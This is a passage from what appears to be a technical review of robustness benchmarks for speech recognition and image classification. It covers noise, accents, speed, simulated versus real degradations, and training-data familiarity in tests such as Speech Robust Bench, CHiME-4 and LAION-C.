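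When the attacker adds the same sound to every recording, the ranking is almost reversed. Of the nine models in the main results, Wav2Vec large had the biggest rise in errors and Whisper base the smallest. Shah and colleagues consider this kind of attack more realistic, so their results are not a good reason for a company that fears sabotage to choose Wav2Vec.

### Languages and speakers

The multilingual models were generally more robust in English than in Spanish. The paper's appendix also has results for German and French. This table averages the rise in WER on audiobooks over five groups of perturbations:

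| | English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whisper large-v2** | 3.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| **Canary-1B** | 8.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| **MMS** | 10.4 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 22.0 |

All three models did best in English, perhaps because they had trained on more English than any other language. But training data may not explain the whole difference. Background noise reduced every model's accuracy most in Spanish, raising Whisper's WER by 7.4 points, compared with 2.6 in German and 3.5 in French. Since the models come from three companies with different training data, the Spanish recordings themselves may be harder to recognise in noise.

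To compare women and men, Shah and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio between their error rates:

$$\text{LWERR} = \log_2 \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{women}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{men}}}$$

A value of 1 means a model makes twice as many errors on women's speech as on men's, and −1 means the reverse. On average, the models made more errors on women's speech in the English and Spanish audiobooks, and more on men's in the TED talks, Common Voice and the AMI meetings. The gap was widest on the Spanish audiobooks, especially for Canary.

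The change in direction between datasets is more likely to come from the small number of speakers than from a real bias against one sex, which should not reverse so easily. The AMI test set has eight men and eight women, the TED talks have ten men and six women, and the Spanish audiobooks have ten of each. Suppose a recogniser gets 9% of the words wrong for every man and 8% for five of the six women, but 26% for the sixth, who has a bad microphone. The average for women is then 11% and the measure is +0.29, but without the sixth woman it would be −0.17.

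The measure also compares total error rates rather than the errors that noise adds, so it can show which group a recogniser serves worse in noise but not which group the noise harms more. If noise raised women's WER from 4% to 14% and men's from 2% to 12%, both would rise by ten percentage points, yet the measure would fall from 1 to 0.22.

### Noise and speed in newer recognisers

Moderate steady noise is no longer a serious problem for many recognisers. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tested recent models at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and found little effect on overall WER. Strong reverberation still raised WER for some of them.

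Real background noise is harder. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested about 40 recognisers on real English recordings. Most of the audio is conversation between pairs of people, but the clips with accents, emotion or background sound come from online videos. The ten best systems got 12.5% to 19.5% of the words wrong with background noise such as traffic or a crowd, and 2.6% to 4.0% with background music. The median error rate across all the systems was 20.5% for noise and 4.8% for music.

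Ayllon and colleagues think that recognisers can easily separate music from speech but struggle with crowd noise because it contains speech. Another possible explanation is that the noisy clips had lower signal-to-noise ratios than the clips with music, since video editors usually turn the music down when someone talks. Speech Robust Bench adds music and noise at the same ratios, so testers could use it to check this.

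ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average WER over the four kinds of recording (6.7%), followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (7.4%), which anyone can download. In conversation, though, Qwen3-ASR had the lowest WER (6.5%), ahead of Google's Chirp 3 (7.1%) and Scribe (7.3%).

The recordings also include emotional speech, which Speech Robust Bench lacks. Scribe got 7.8% of the words wrong when people were excited, amused or laughing, but 4.2% when they expressed strong negative emotions such as anger. All ten leading systems did worse on the cheerful speech, by 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points. Ayllon and colleagues suspect that training data contain too little of it.

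The systems also still differ in how well they handle accents. Scribe's WER was 2.2 points higher for non-native speakers than for native ones, and AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had a gap of 8.0 points. The accent set is only about an hour long, with ten clips for each of 23 accents, so it is too small to support firm conclusions about any single accent.

Inserted text can still greatly raise a model's average WER. On the noise test in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B, which came second in Speech Robust Bench, had an average WER of 90.3%, compared with 33.8% for Whisper large-v3. Nearly all of the gap came from one of the test's three parts, where Parakeet's WER was 211.6%. On the other two, the models were within about a point of each other.

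Fast speech is a problem for some newer models as well. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded people discussing research papers, then sped up the recordings by half or added white noise. These are the word error rates for the Australian speaker:

| | Normal | 1.5 times the speed | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CrisperWhisper** | 5.1% | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| **Phi-4** | 8.6% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
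| **Whisper large** | 18.2% | 26.0% | 22.5% |

CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper modified to write down every "um" and false start, lost its entire lead over Phi-4 at the higher speed. Its lead at normal speed may be partly artificial, because Jin and colleagues made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and Whisper usually leaves out fillers, which count as deletions. But this doesn't explain why CrisperWhisper's WER rose by 20 points at the higher speed and Whisper's by only eight. The pattern was the same for the Indian speaker.

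The modification may have made CrisperWhisper less robust than Whisper. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, CrisperWhisper had a WER of 57.2% in noise and 7.3% with music, which is consistent with this. The evidence on speed is limited, though, because the study had only one speaker per accent.

### Voice assistants at a bank

A voice assistant's transcription errors matter only if they change what the assistant does. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) at NatWest, a British bank, measured both the errors and their effect on the assistant for financial questions, such as how much a customer spent at a shop last year. They recorded 2,919 questions from 90 people in a quiet setting, then altered the recordings. The table gives the average WER over all the recognisers.

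| Condition | Alteration | WER |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | None | 6.0% |
| **Reverberation** | Room echo with an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 9.8% |
| **Noise** | Noise, music or babble at 20 to −5 dB | 11.8% |
| **Telephony** | Telephone compression and narrow bandwidth | 12.9% |
| **Overlap** | Competing speakers at 20 to 5 dB | 20.0% |
| **Environment** | Several device and compression effects together, with a quieter speaker | 28.6% |

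Competing speakers hurt recognition more than noise did, even though the noise reached a much lower signal-to-noise ratio. Results were worst in the combined condition. Speech Robust Bench doesn't test combined conditions or telephone compression.

Haq and colleagues tested 11 configurations of recent recognisers. This table shows the WER of seven of them by the speaker's accent, averaged over the six conditions:

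| | Scottish | Southern English | Other British | Non-British | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-ASR-1.7B** | 11.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| **Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, in chunks** | 22.2% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| **Cohere** | 14.8% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| **Nemotron Streaming, fine-tuned** | 15.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| **Parakeet TDT 0.6B** | 15.5% | 16.7% | 18.2% | 16.2% | 16.6% |
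| **Whisper Turbo** | 16.1% | 18.2% | 17.8% | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| **Distil-Whisper** | 16.7% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.4% |

Scottish speakers had a lower WER than speakers from southern England in eight of the 11 configurations, although the researchers began from the view that recognisers struggle with regional British accents. In GigaSpeechBench, Scottish English had been the hardest accent for most systems. The manner of speaking and the recordings probably account for part of that earlier result, since GigaSpeechBench used spontaneous speech from YouTube, while the bank customers' questions were short and came from a prepared list.

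The clear exception is Qwen3-ASR when it processes audio in one-second chunks, as a voice assistant might do to respond faster. Its WER on Scottish speech was 22.2%, compared with 11.4% when it received the whole recording. Chunking must be responsible for the increase, since the accent was the same in both cases.

The language model Gemma 4 then used each transcript to fill in five fields of a database query, such as the period and the shop. An answer counted as an exact match only if all five fields agreed with the reference answer. To get the reference answers, the researchers ran a language model ten times on the correct text of each question, took the majority result and checked it by hand. Exact match therefore mainly measures whether transcription errors change the query.

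Configurations with lower WER generally had more exact matches (correlation −0.93). Qwen3-ASR with whole recordings had both the lowest WER and the highest share of exact matches, 73.7%. The correlation was between −0.87 and −0.98 for three of the four accent groups, but only −0.29 for Scottish speakers, largely because WER rose much more than failures did for the chunked version of Qwen3-ASR.

That version often added filler words but kept the words that mattered. With competing speakers at 5 dB, it had the highest WER in the study, 49.8%, yet 67% of its queries were exact matches. It got "groceries" right 86.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for Whisper Turbo.

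Errors in a few important words caused many of the problems. Across all the tests, the recognisers correctly transcribed the name of one common British shop only 56.3% of the time and "last quarter" 43.3% of the time. They also turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asks about the last 60 days may get an answer about the last 16, with no sign of the error. When a recogniser turned a question about spending at Tesco into "Hi Monte Santesco last year", the assistant gave no answer, so the customer at least knew to try again.

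### Whole conversations with a simulated caller

A caller can also correct a misunderstanding, which a test of single questions can't capture. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) built *EVA-Bench*, in which a program phones a voice agent and tries to complete a task such as rebooking a flight. A call succeeds if the agent leaves the company's database in exactly the right state. The researchers tested 12 agents with an ordinary caller, then added a French accent, background café noise, or both.

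Seven of the agents were cascades, which transcribe the caller's speech, pass the text to a language model and convert its reply to speech. Three were speech-to-speech models, which process the audio directly. The other two combined both approaches.

In the cascades, the accent alone or the noise alone lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 10 percentage points. Together they lowered it by 19, roughly the sum of the two effects. For the speech-to-speech models, noise alone lowered it by 4 points, and the average drop with both was no more than 5. On the full set of tasks with an ordinary caller, the cascades completed an average of 51% and the speech-to-speech models 52%, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the smaller drops.

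Noise still lowered the speech-to-speech models' timing scores, which measure interruptions and long silences, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cascades' scores fell by 0.12. The study tested only three speech-to-speech models and one synthetic accent, so it can't establish that the speech-to-speech design is more robust in general.

Bogavelli and colleagues suspect that speech recognition is the bottleneck in the cascades. The share of names, dates and codes that a cascade transcribed correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks it completed. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks, while the others completed 60%.

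But the seven cascades also used different language models, so the correlation may overstate the role of recognition. Two of them used the recogniser Nova-3, from Deepgram. The one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of its tasks, and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

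## Do artificial perturbations predict results on real recordings?

The most serious reason for doubt comes from image research. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, including corruptions, adversarial attacks and several natural distribution shifts. It found that robustness to corruptions was a poor guide to robustness on new, unaltered photographs.

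### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Their result depends on how they measured robustness. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a new one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses 14 points and the first only five, but ranking them by accuracy on the new set would still put the second ahead, mostly because it is a better classifier in general.

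Taori and colleagues therefore compared each classifier with ordinary ones of the same standard accuracy. They defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new set, and β(x) is the accuracy on the new set that an ordinary classifier with standard accuracy x would have. To estimate β, they converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)) and fitted a straight line to the results of 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness. If ordinary classifiers with 80% and 90% typically get 70% and 80% on the new set, the two classifiers in the example have effective robustness of +5 and −4 points.

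One of the new sets was ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating ImageNet's original collection process. For ordinary classifiers, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. For the other classifiers, which had special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between classifiers. The correlation for effective robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05.

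This is good evidence against treating an average over many corruptions as a measure of general robustness. It is much weaker evidence about whether artificial fog predicts results in real fog, because nobody selected ImageNetV2's photographs for fog, blur or noise. There was also little variation to predict, since none of the more accurate classifiers exceeded its expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 by more than 2.1 points. Taori and colleagues say that particular corruptions may still predict particular natural shifts, and in their results brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most. But classifiers trained with those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

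### Snow, fog and night

Later studies reported much higher correlations. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) compared how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2, and found a correlation of 0.86. However, the study did not subtract the accuracy that an ordinary classifier would have, and its models range from the small ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on far more data, so differences in the models' general quality probably account for part of the correlation.

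Their evidence on how to choose corruptions is more useful. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories so that training on one corruption tends to help with others in its category. They then generated many random benchmarks and compared them with five natural shifts. Benchmarks with two corruptions from every category had an average correlation of 0.74 with those shifts, which fell to 0.68 as the categories became less evenly represented. That supports averaging within categories first, as Speech Robust Bench does.

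The best evidence about particular corruptions comes from street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. They compared results on artificially corrupted pictures and on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. Averaged over 15 corruptions, the correlation was 0.76. It was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between the brightness corruption and real night scenes. The low correlation for night scenes is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

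Artificial frost predicted results in real fog (0.68) better than artificial fog did. A corruption therefore doesn't have to resemble the real condition to be useful, and one named after that condition can be nearly useless. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers no longer need to photograph real bad weather. Like Laugros and colleagues, they did not correct for accuracy on clean pictures, and better models would tend to do well on both the artificial and real sets anyway.

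### Why sound is easier to simulate

Simulated sound can be more realistic than simulated fog, partly because sound waves add together. A room also acts almost exactly as a linear filter, so doubling the strength of a voice doubles every echo of it. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, describe speech at a distant microphone as

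$$x_r(t) = (x * h_s)(t) + \sum_i (n_i * h_i)(t) + d(t)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, x is the clean speech, and h_s is the room's impulse response from the speaker's position to the microphone. Each nᵢ is a noise from one spot, such as a ringing phone, and has its own impulse response hᵢ. The last term, d, is noise from all directions, such as ventilation. If a program has accurate recordings of every term, its output should be very close to what the microphone would have picked up.

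The equation assumes that nobody moves and that the noise doesn't affect the speaker. But people raise their voices in noise (the Lombard effect) and turn their heads, and each movement changes h_s. In the real recordings for the CHiME-3 challenge, the speakers held a tablet 20 to 50 centimetres from their mouths. To estimate the speech at the tablet from a microphone close to the mouth, the organisers had to calculate a new filter about four times a second, partly because of such movements.

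The results also depend on which clean speech is perturbed. *Back to Basics* applies the same perturbations to read sentences and to real conversations in its benchmark, WildASR. The table gives the average rise in WER, in percentage points, for seven recognisers on English speech.

| | Read sentences | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Distant microphone** | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| **Clipping** | 11.5 | 10.7 |
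| **Landline telephone** | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| **Reverberation** | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| **Bursts of noise between stretches of speech** | 2.5 | 67.7 |
| **Older mobile phone** | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The order of difficulty in one column barely predicts the order in the other. Bursts of noise did almost no harm in read sentences, but in conversations the average WER reached 87.6%. A few recognisers that inserted long stretches of text may account for much of that error. Speech Robust Bench applies its perturbations only to audiobooks and prepared talks, so it could miss this kind of weakness. Neither benchmark adds noise to overlapping speech.

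### Training on simulated sound

Developers can train on simulated noise to improve recognition in real noise, and testers can use it to find out which recogniser is best, but success in one use does not guarantee success in the other. Suppose recogniser A has a lower WER than recogniser B in simulated noise (10% against 12%) but a higher one in real noise (20% against 15%). Training both on simulated noise might reduce all four rates by a fifth, but the simulated test would still rank A first even though B is better in real noise.

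There is strong evidence that training on artificially perturbed speech helps on real recordings. Ko and colleagues trained a recogniser on telephone speech and tested it on five hours of real speech recorded from a distance. For some versions of the recogniser, they added copies of the training data with reverberation, using real and simulated impulse responses. The real ones came from three public collections. A program generated the simulated ones by treating the walls of imaginary rooms as mirrors and calculating when each reflection would arrive.

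| Training data | WER on real distant speech |
|---|---|
| **Clean speech only** | 56.3% |
| **With simulated rooms** | 40.4% |
| **With real rooms** | 38.6% |
| **With simulated rooms and noises from single spots** | 34.9% |
| **With real rooms and noises from single spots** | 34.7% |

Simulated room impulse responses gave almost 90% of the benefit of real ones, and the difference shrank to 0.2 points once the researchers added noises. This is a little surprising, because the simulated responses lacked the dense late echoes of real rooms.

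Training with realistic noise also helps more than training with generic noise. *SimClass* (2025) trained a recogniser for classrooms with either simulated classroom noise or a recording of adults talking. On one set of real classroom recordings, WER was 32.9% with the simulated classroom noise and 35.1% with the adult voices. In the related *RealClass* (2025), simulated room echo lowered WER on real classroom speech by about two points and simulated babble by about three, but the combination did slightly worse. The researchers suspected that the echo and the babble did not match acoustically.

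Current recognisers still benefit from training on simulated damage. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) adjusted their simulation until it fitted real recordings well, then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR further on about two million simulated clips, many of which combined several kinds of damage. On real recordings with mixed damage, WER fell from 3.3% to 2.7%, about the same proportion as on simulated ones (5.4% to 4.6%). But on real recordings from distant microphones it rose slightly, from 2.2% to 2.4%. The gain on mixed damage, like the one Likhomanenko and colleagues found on CHiME-6 after noise training, shows that artificial noise is good training material, but not that a test with artificial noise would rank recognisers correctly.

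### Do simulated tests rank recognisers correctly?

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports tests of Whisper on both artificially perturbed audio and real recordings. It compares Whisper large-v2 with a Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech. Both had a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech, so any difference between them on other data is a difference in effective robustness. On 13 other test sets, Whisper made an average of 55% fewer errors. On Common Voice, Whisper's WER was 9.0% and Wav2Vec's was 29.9%. On CHiME-6, the rates were 25.5% and 65.8%.

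The developers also added noise to LibriSpeech and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, two of them along with other data. At 40 dB, where the noise is very faint, many of these models beat Whisper. In pub noise below 10 dB, all of them did worse than Whisper. Whisper therefore did best under strong artificial noise, as it did on the real recordings, but not under faint noise. However, this is close to a single comparison, between Whisper and models trained mostly on audiobooks, and Whisper's more varied training data could explain its lead both in strong noise and on real recordings.

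Speech Robust Bench tests the same models with artificial perturbations and on real recordings. For the nine English models in Shah and colleagues' main results, scores with added background noise and scores on real accented speech have a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between five strong models and four weak ones, and among the five strong models alone it is about 0.5. Accents also pose a different difficulty from noise, so the agreement probably reflects each model's overall robustness.

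A direct test needs simulated and real versions of the same condition. The CHiME-3 challenge provided 1,320 real and 1,320 simulated test recordings. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) reviewed the results in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* and found that most methods behaved consistently on both. The exception was one kind of beamforming, a technique that combines signals from several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction. Earlier work had found that related methods look misleadingly good on simulated data. Beamforming relies on small differences between the microphones' signals, so it is probably more sensitive to flaws in a simulation than a recogniser with one microphone.

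The successor challenge, CHiME-4, uses the same recordings with fewer microphones, and Xie and colleagues ran recent recognisers on it. They also used NOIZEUS, which consists of clean sentences with added noise at 0 to 15 dB, and VOiCES, for which researchers played speech through loudspeakers in real rooms and recorded it with distant microphones. These are the word error rates of 11 systems from other developers:

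| | LibriSpeech, clean | CHiME-4, simulated | CHiME-4, real | NOIZEUS, added noise | VOiCES, real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-ASR** | 1.6% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| **Doubao** | 2.9% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| **Parakeet v3** | 1.9% | 8.8% | 6.6% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| **Step-Audio 2 mini** | 1.4% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 10.6% |
| **Kimi-Audio** | 1.3% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 14.1% | 11.6% |
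| **Canary-1B-v2** | 2.2% | 9.7% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| **Whisper large-v3** | 1.8% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| **Voxtral Mini** | 1.9% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 12.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1.8% | 5.7% | 6.6% | 26.8% | 13.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Omni** | 2.4% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 19.2% | 18.9% |
| **GPT-4o Transcribe** | 1.8% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 22.9% | 22.7% |

On CHiME-4, the simulated and real results have a rank correlation of 0.68. Results on clean LibriSpeech predict the order on the real CHiME-4 recordings better (0.88), which is a version of Taori and colleagues' objection. After controlling for the LibriSpeech results, the correlation between simulated and real results falls to about 0.15. This figure depends heavily on Gemini, the only system that did better on the simulated recordings than on the real ones. Without Gemini, it is about 0.56. Eleven systems are too few to settle whether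 simulated recordings help predict real results beyond what LibriSpeech predicts.

LibriSpeech barely predicts the order of recognisers on the harder VOiCES test, with a rank correlation of 0.08, while NOIZEUS predicts it well, with a correlation of 0.85. Correcting for the LibriSpeech results leaves the NOIZEUS correlation practically unchanged. Doubao, for example, had the worst WER on clean audiobooks but the second best on both NOIZEUS and VOiCES, so anyone choosing a recogniser for distant microphones by its clean score would have rejected one of the best.

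So added noise can reveal differences between recognisers that don't show up on clean speech, at least when the noise is strong, but it doesn't do so for every kind of real recording. NOIZEUS predicted the ranking of recognisers on the real CHiME-4 recordings poorly (0.24), perhaps because those recordings are much easier. The real CHiME-4 recordings predicted the ranking on VOiCES no better (0.05), so results on one set of real recordings don't necessarily predict results on another. VOiCES is also a favourable case for simulation, because its speech is played through loudspeakers and so doesn't include people raising their voices or interrupting each other.

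Xie and colleagues' benchmark allows a comparison by type of damage. It has 3,500 simulated clips and 1,500 real ones, collected from the internet and 16 volunteers. For seven outside systems, the rank correlation between simulated and real results is 0.79 for echo and for recording faults, 0.64 for noise, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for distant and obstructed microphones. With so few systems, only a correlation of about 0.79 or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The lowest two values may partly reflect how easy the real clips for those conditions were. Every system had a WER between 1.6% and 5.1% on them, so small differences could change the ranking.

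Simulated noise could still make individual systems look far better or worse than they were in real noise. GPT-4o Transcribe had a WER of 45.8% in simulated noise and 13.2% in real noise, while Kimi-Audio's WER rose from 14.6% to 35.1%. The real and simulated clips contain different speech, which may explain part of these differences.

### The right order, the wrong error rate

A simulated test can rank recognisers correctly even when its error rates are far from the real ones. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) had speech generators read the sentences from 507 real Turkish recordings, then compared 19 recognisers on the generated and real versions. About 90% of pairs of recognisers were in the same order on both versions when one generator used a standard voice, and about 97% were when the generated speech was a good imitation of each real speaker's voice. *SCENEBench*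 (2026) found that the overall order of models that perform other audio tasks also mostly held on human recordings, although the order within single tasks changed.

However, the 507 sentences in the standard voice gave an estimate of the real WER only about as accurate as one from nine randomly chosen real recordings. That voice was too easy to recognise. When Tuncer and colleagues gave each sentence the background noise, frequency balance and compression of its real counterpart, the estimate became as accurate as one from 45 real recordings. With generic noise at 20 dB instead, it was only as accurate as one from 15.

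Neither kind of degradation helped identify which sentences were hard. Imitating the speaker helped with two of the three generators, so some of the difficulty must come from how a person talks. In a more extreme example from *Back to Basics*, Whisper large-v3 got 3.7% of the words wrong in generated children's speech and 21.7% in recordings of real children.

On this evidence, if one recogniser does much worse than another in strong simulated noise or echo, it will probably also do worse on real recordings with similar damage. A gap of one or two points is too small to justify choosing one over the other, and a simulated WER shouldn't be used to forecast the real one. To find out how much more these tests can predict, researchers would need to run several dozen recognisers on clean, simulated and real versions of the same sentences, with speakers who move, interrupt and raise their voices.

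## Does a high score still show robustness when models train on web-scale data?

A recogniser may do well in artificial noise because it copes with unfamiliar sound, or because it has trained on thousands of hours of noisy recordings. ImageNet-C could once be used to tell these explanations apart for image classifiers, because the models had trained on mostly clean photographs and not on the test corruptions.

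Many image models now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including blurred, grainy and badly compressed ones. A high score on ImageNet-C may then show only that the model's training data contained similar corruptions.

### How much exposure is enough?

Models could become familiar with the test corruptions even without web data, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). AugMix, for example, excludes blur from training, but it blends shifted copies of a picture, and the result can look much like motion blur. To find out how much such resemblance mattered, the researchers made ten new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, such as sparkles and checkerboards. They set the strengths so that a ResNet-50 with standard training found both sets about equally hard. These are average error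 rates for ResNet-50 networks:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| **AutoAugment** | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| **Patch Gaussian** | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| **AugMix** | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| **DeepAugment with AugMix** | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lowered the error rate by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix lowered it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new corruptions, so more of its benefit carried over to them.

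A model may learn to handle a corruption from very few examples of it. In a smaller experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise. The error rate on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. If large models learn in the same way, a web collection with few blurred pictures could still teach them to handle blur.

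### LAION-C

*LAION-C* (ICML 2025) tries to restore the original test by using distortions that are rare even on the web. It is named after LAION, a family of huge public collections of web images. The benchmark applies six distortions, at five levels each, to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, producing about 131,000 images. The photographs fall into 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. The designers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could do no better than guess.

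They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The table gives the accuracy of an older network, of EVA-G (the model with the best average in the detailed results), and of the people. Guessing would give about 6% accuracy.

| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mosaic** | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 28.0% | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
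| **Vertical lines** | Redraws the picture in short strokes | 18.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| **Glitch** | Shifts parts of the picture and its colours sideways | 20.8% | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| **Luminance checkerboard** | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4% | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| **Geometric shapes** | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 21.2% | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
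| **Stickers** | Covers the picture with patches of other photographs | 7.0% | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| **Average** | | 19.9% | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

EVA-G beat the best person by a wide margin on three distortions and lost on the other three. Another model, EVA02-L, narrowly beat the best person on vertical lines and came within half a point on the glitch effect. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed every model on distorted pictures.

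The human scores are less precise than the model scores. Students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category. They gave 11,400 responses, 600 each, but each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each distortion. The "best person" average of 55.2% therefore combines scores from several people.

Models may also have identified objects in ways that people would not. The stickers cover 66% to 92% of the object on average, depending on the level, and the researchers suspect that models used the remaining background. For example, visible water makes a boat easier to guess.

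To check that the distorted images could still be recognized, the researchers trained one model further on 336,000 distorted pictures. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the pictures still contained enough information for a model to do much better. The experiment also shows that the benchmark would quickly stop measuring robustness if developers trained on it.

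### Is LAION-C really unfamiliar?

The researchers give three kinds of evidence that it is. They easily found pictures in LAION that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching for terms related to them. Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) between LAION and LAION-C was also about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. To calculate FID, a program passes two collections of images through a neural network, takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features, and computes

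$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Low scores on LAION-C are weak evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to models, since a distortion can also be hard because it hides much of the image. FID is better evidence, but it compares whole collections of images. Mintun and colleagues found that the distance from a test corruption to the closest training alteration predicted errors well, while the distance between the average test corruption and the average training alteration predicted them poorly. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, so a large web collection may well contain some. LAION-C is probably less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION, but nobody has shown that it is entirely new to them.

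LAION-C separates models well. The 16 vision models in the detailed results have accuracies between 77% and 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and between 19% and 68% on LAION-C. Nine models trained on LAION have a reported standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other benchmarks. Much of the 27% probably comes from differences between severity levels, since the four LAION-trained models in the detailed results average between 36% and 57%.

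ImageNet-C still has some use. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both. Familiarity may have inflated the ImageNet-C scores without greatly changing which models were better.

### Which sounds are still unfamiliar?

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, made a similar argument about speech before LAION-C existed. It notes that the best recognisers had a WER on clean LibriSpeech far below the 5.8% reported for people, yet models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. The paper's explanation is that people take the test without preparation, while the models have trained on hundreds of hours of the same kind of speech.

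OpenAI therefore tested Whisper without training it on the datasets' own training recordings, so the datasets were new to it. Whisper's training data still covered the conditions in them, because its 680,000 hours of web audio come from many environments and recording set-ups. OpenAI at first added no noise or other alterations because it expected this variety to be enough. More exposure clearly improves Whisper's accuracy. Across languages, its WER halved for every 16-fold increase in the amount of training speech.

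Other developers mix noise, music and room echo into their training recordings, so most of Speech Robust Bench's environmental perturbations resemble what current recognisers were trained on. Some of its special effects, such as the strongest tremolo, are probably rarer in training data, as is speech with everything below 3,000 Hz removed. The adversarial attacks are tailored to each model, so none of the models has encountered them in training.

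Listening experiments offer better candidates for a speech version of LAION-C. People can understand the "repackaged" speech that Adolfi and colleagues used, but it hardly ever occurs outside a laboratory, so a recogniser that succeeded on it would probably not have learned to do so from the web.

A restaurant that wants to take drive-through orders needs a recogniser that works with engines running, whether the recogniser generalised to engine noise or trained on it. The restaurant therefore doesn't need a test that uses perturbations absent from the training data. Unfamiliar perturbations matter more for conditions that nobody has thought to test, such as a new headset that distorts speech in its own way. They also matter to researchers who want to know whether a training method improves generalisation or just covers more cases.

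If a model saw the test data in training, that is a problem for everyone, including the restaurant, because the model may score better on the test than on the restaurant's own recordings.

### Repeating the test's mistakes

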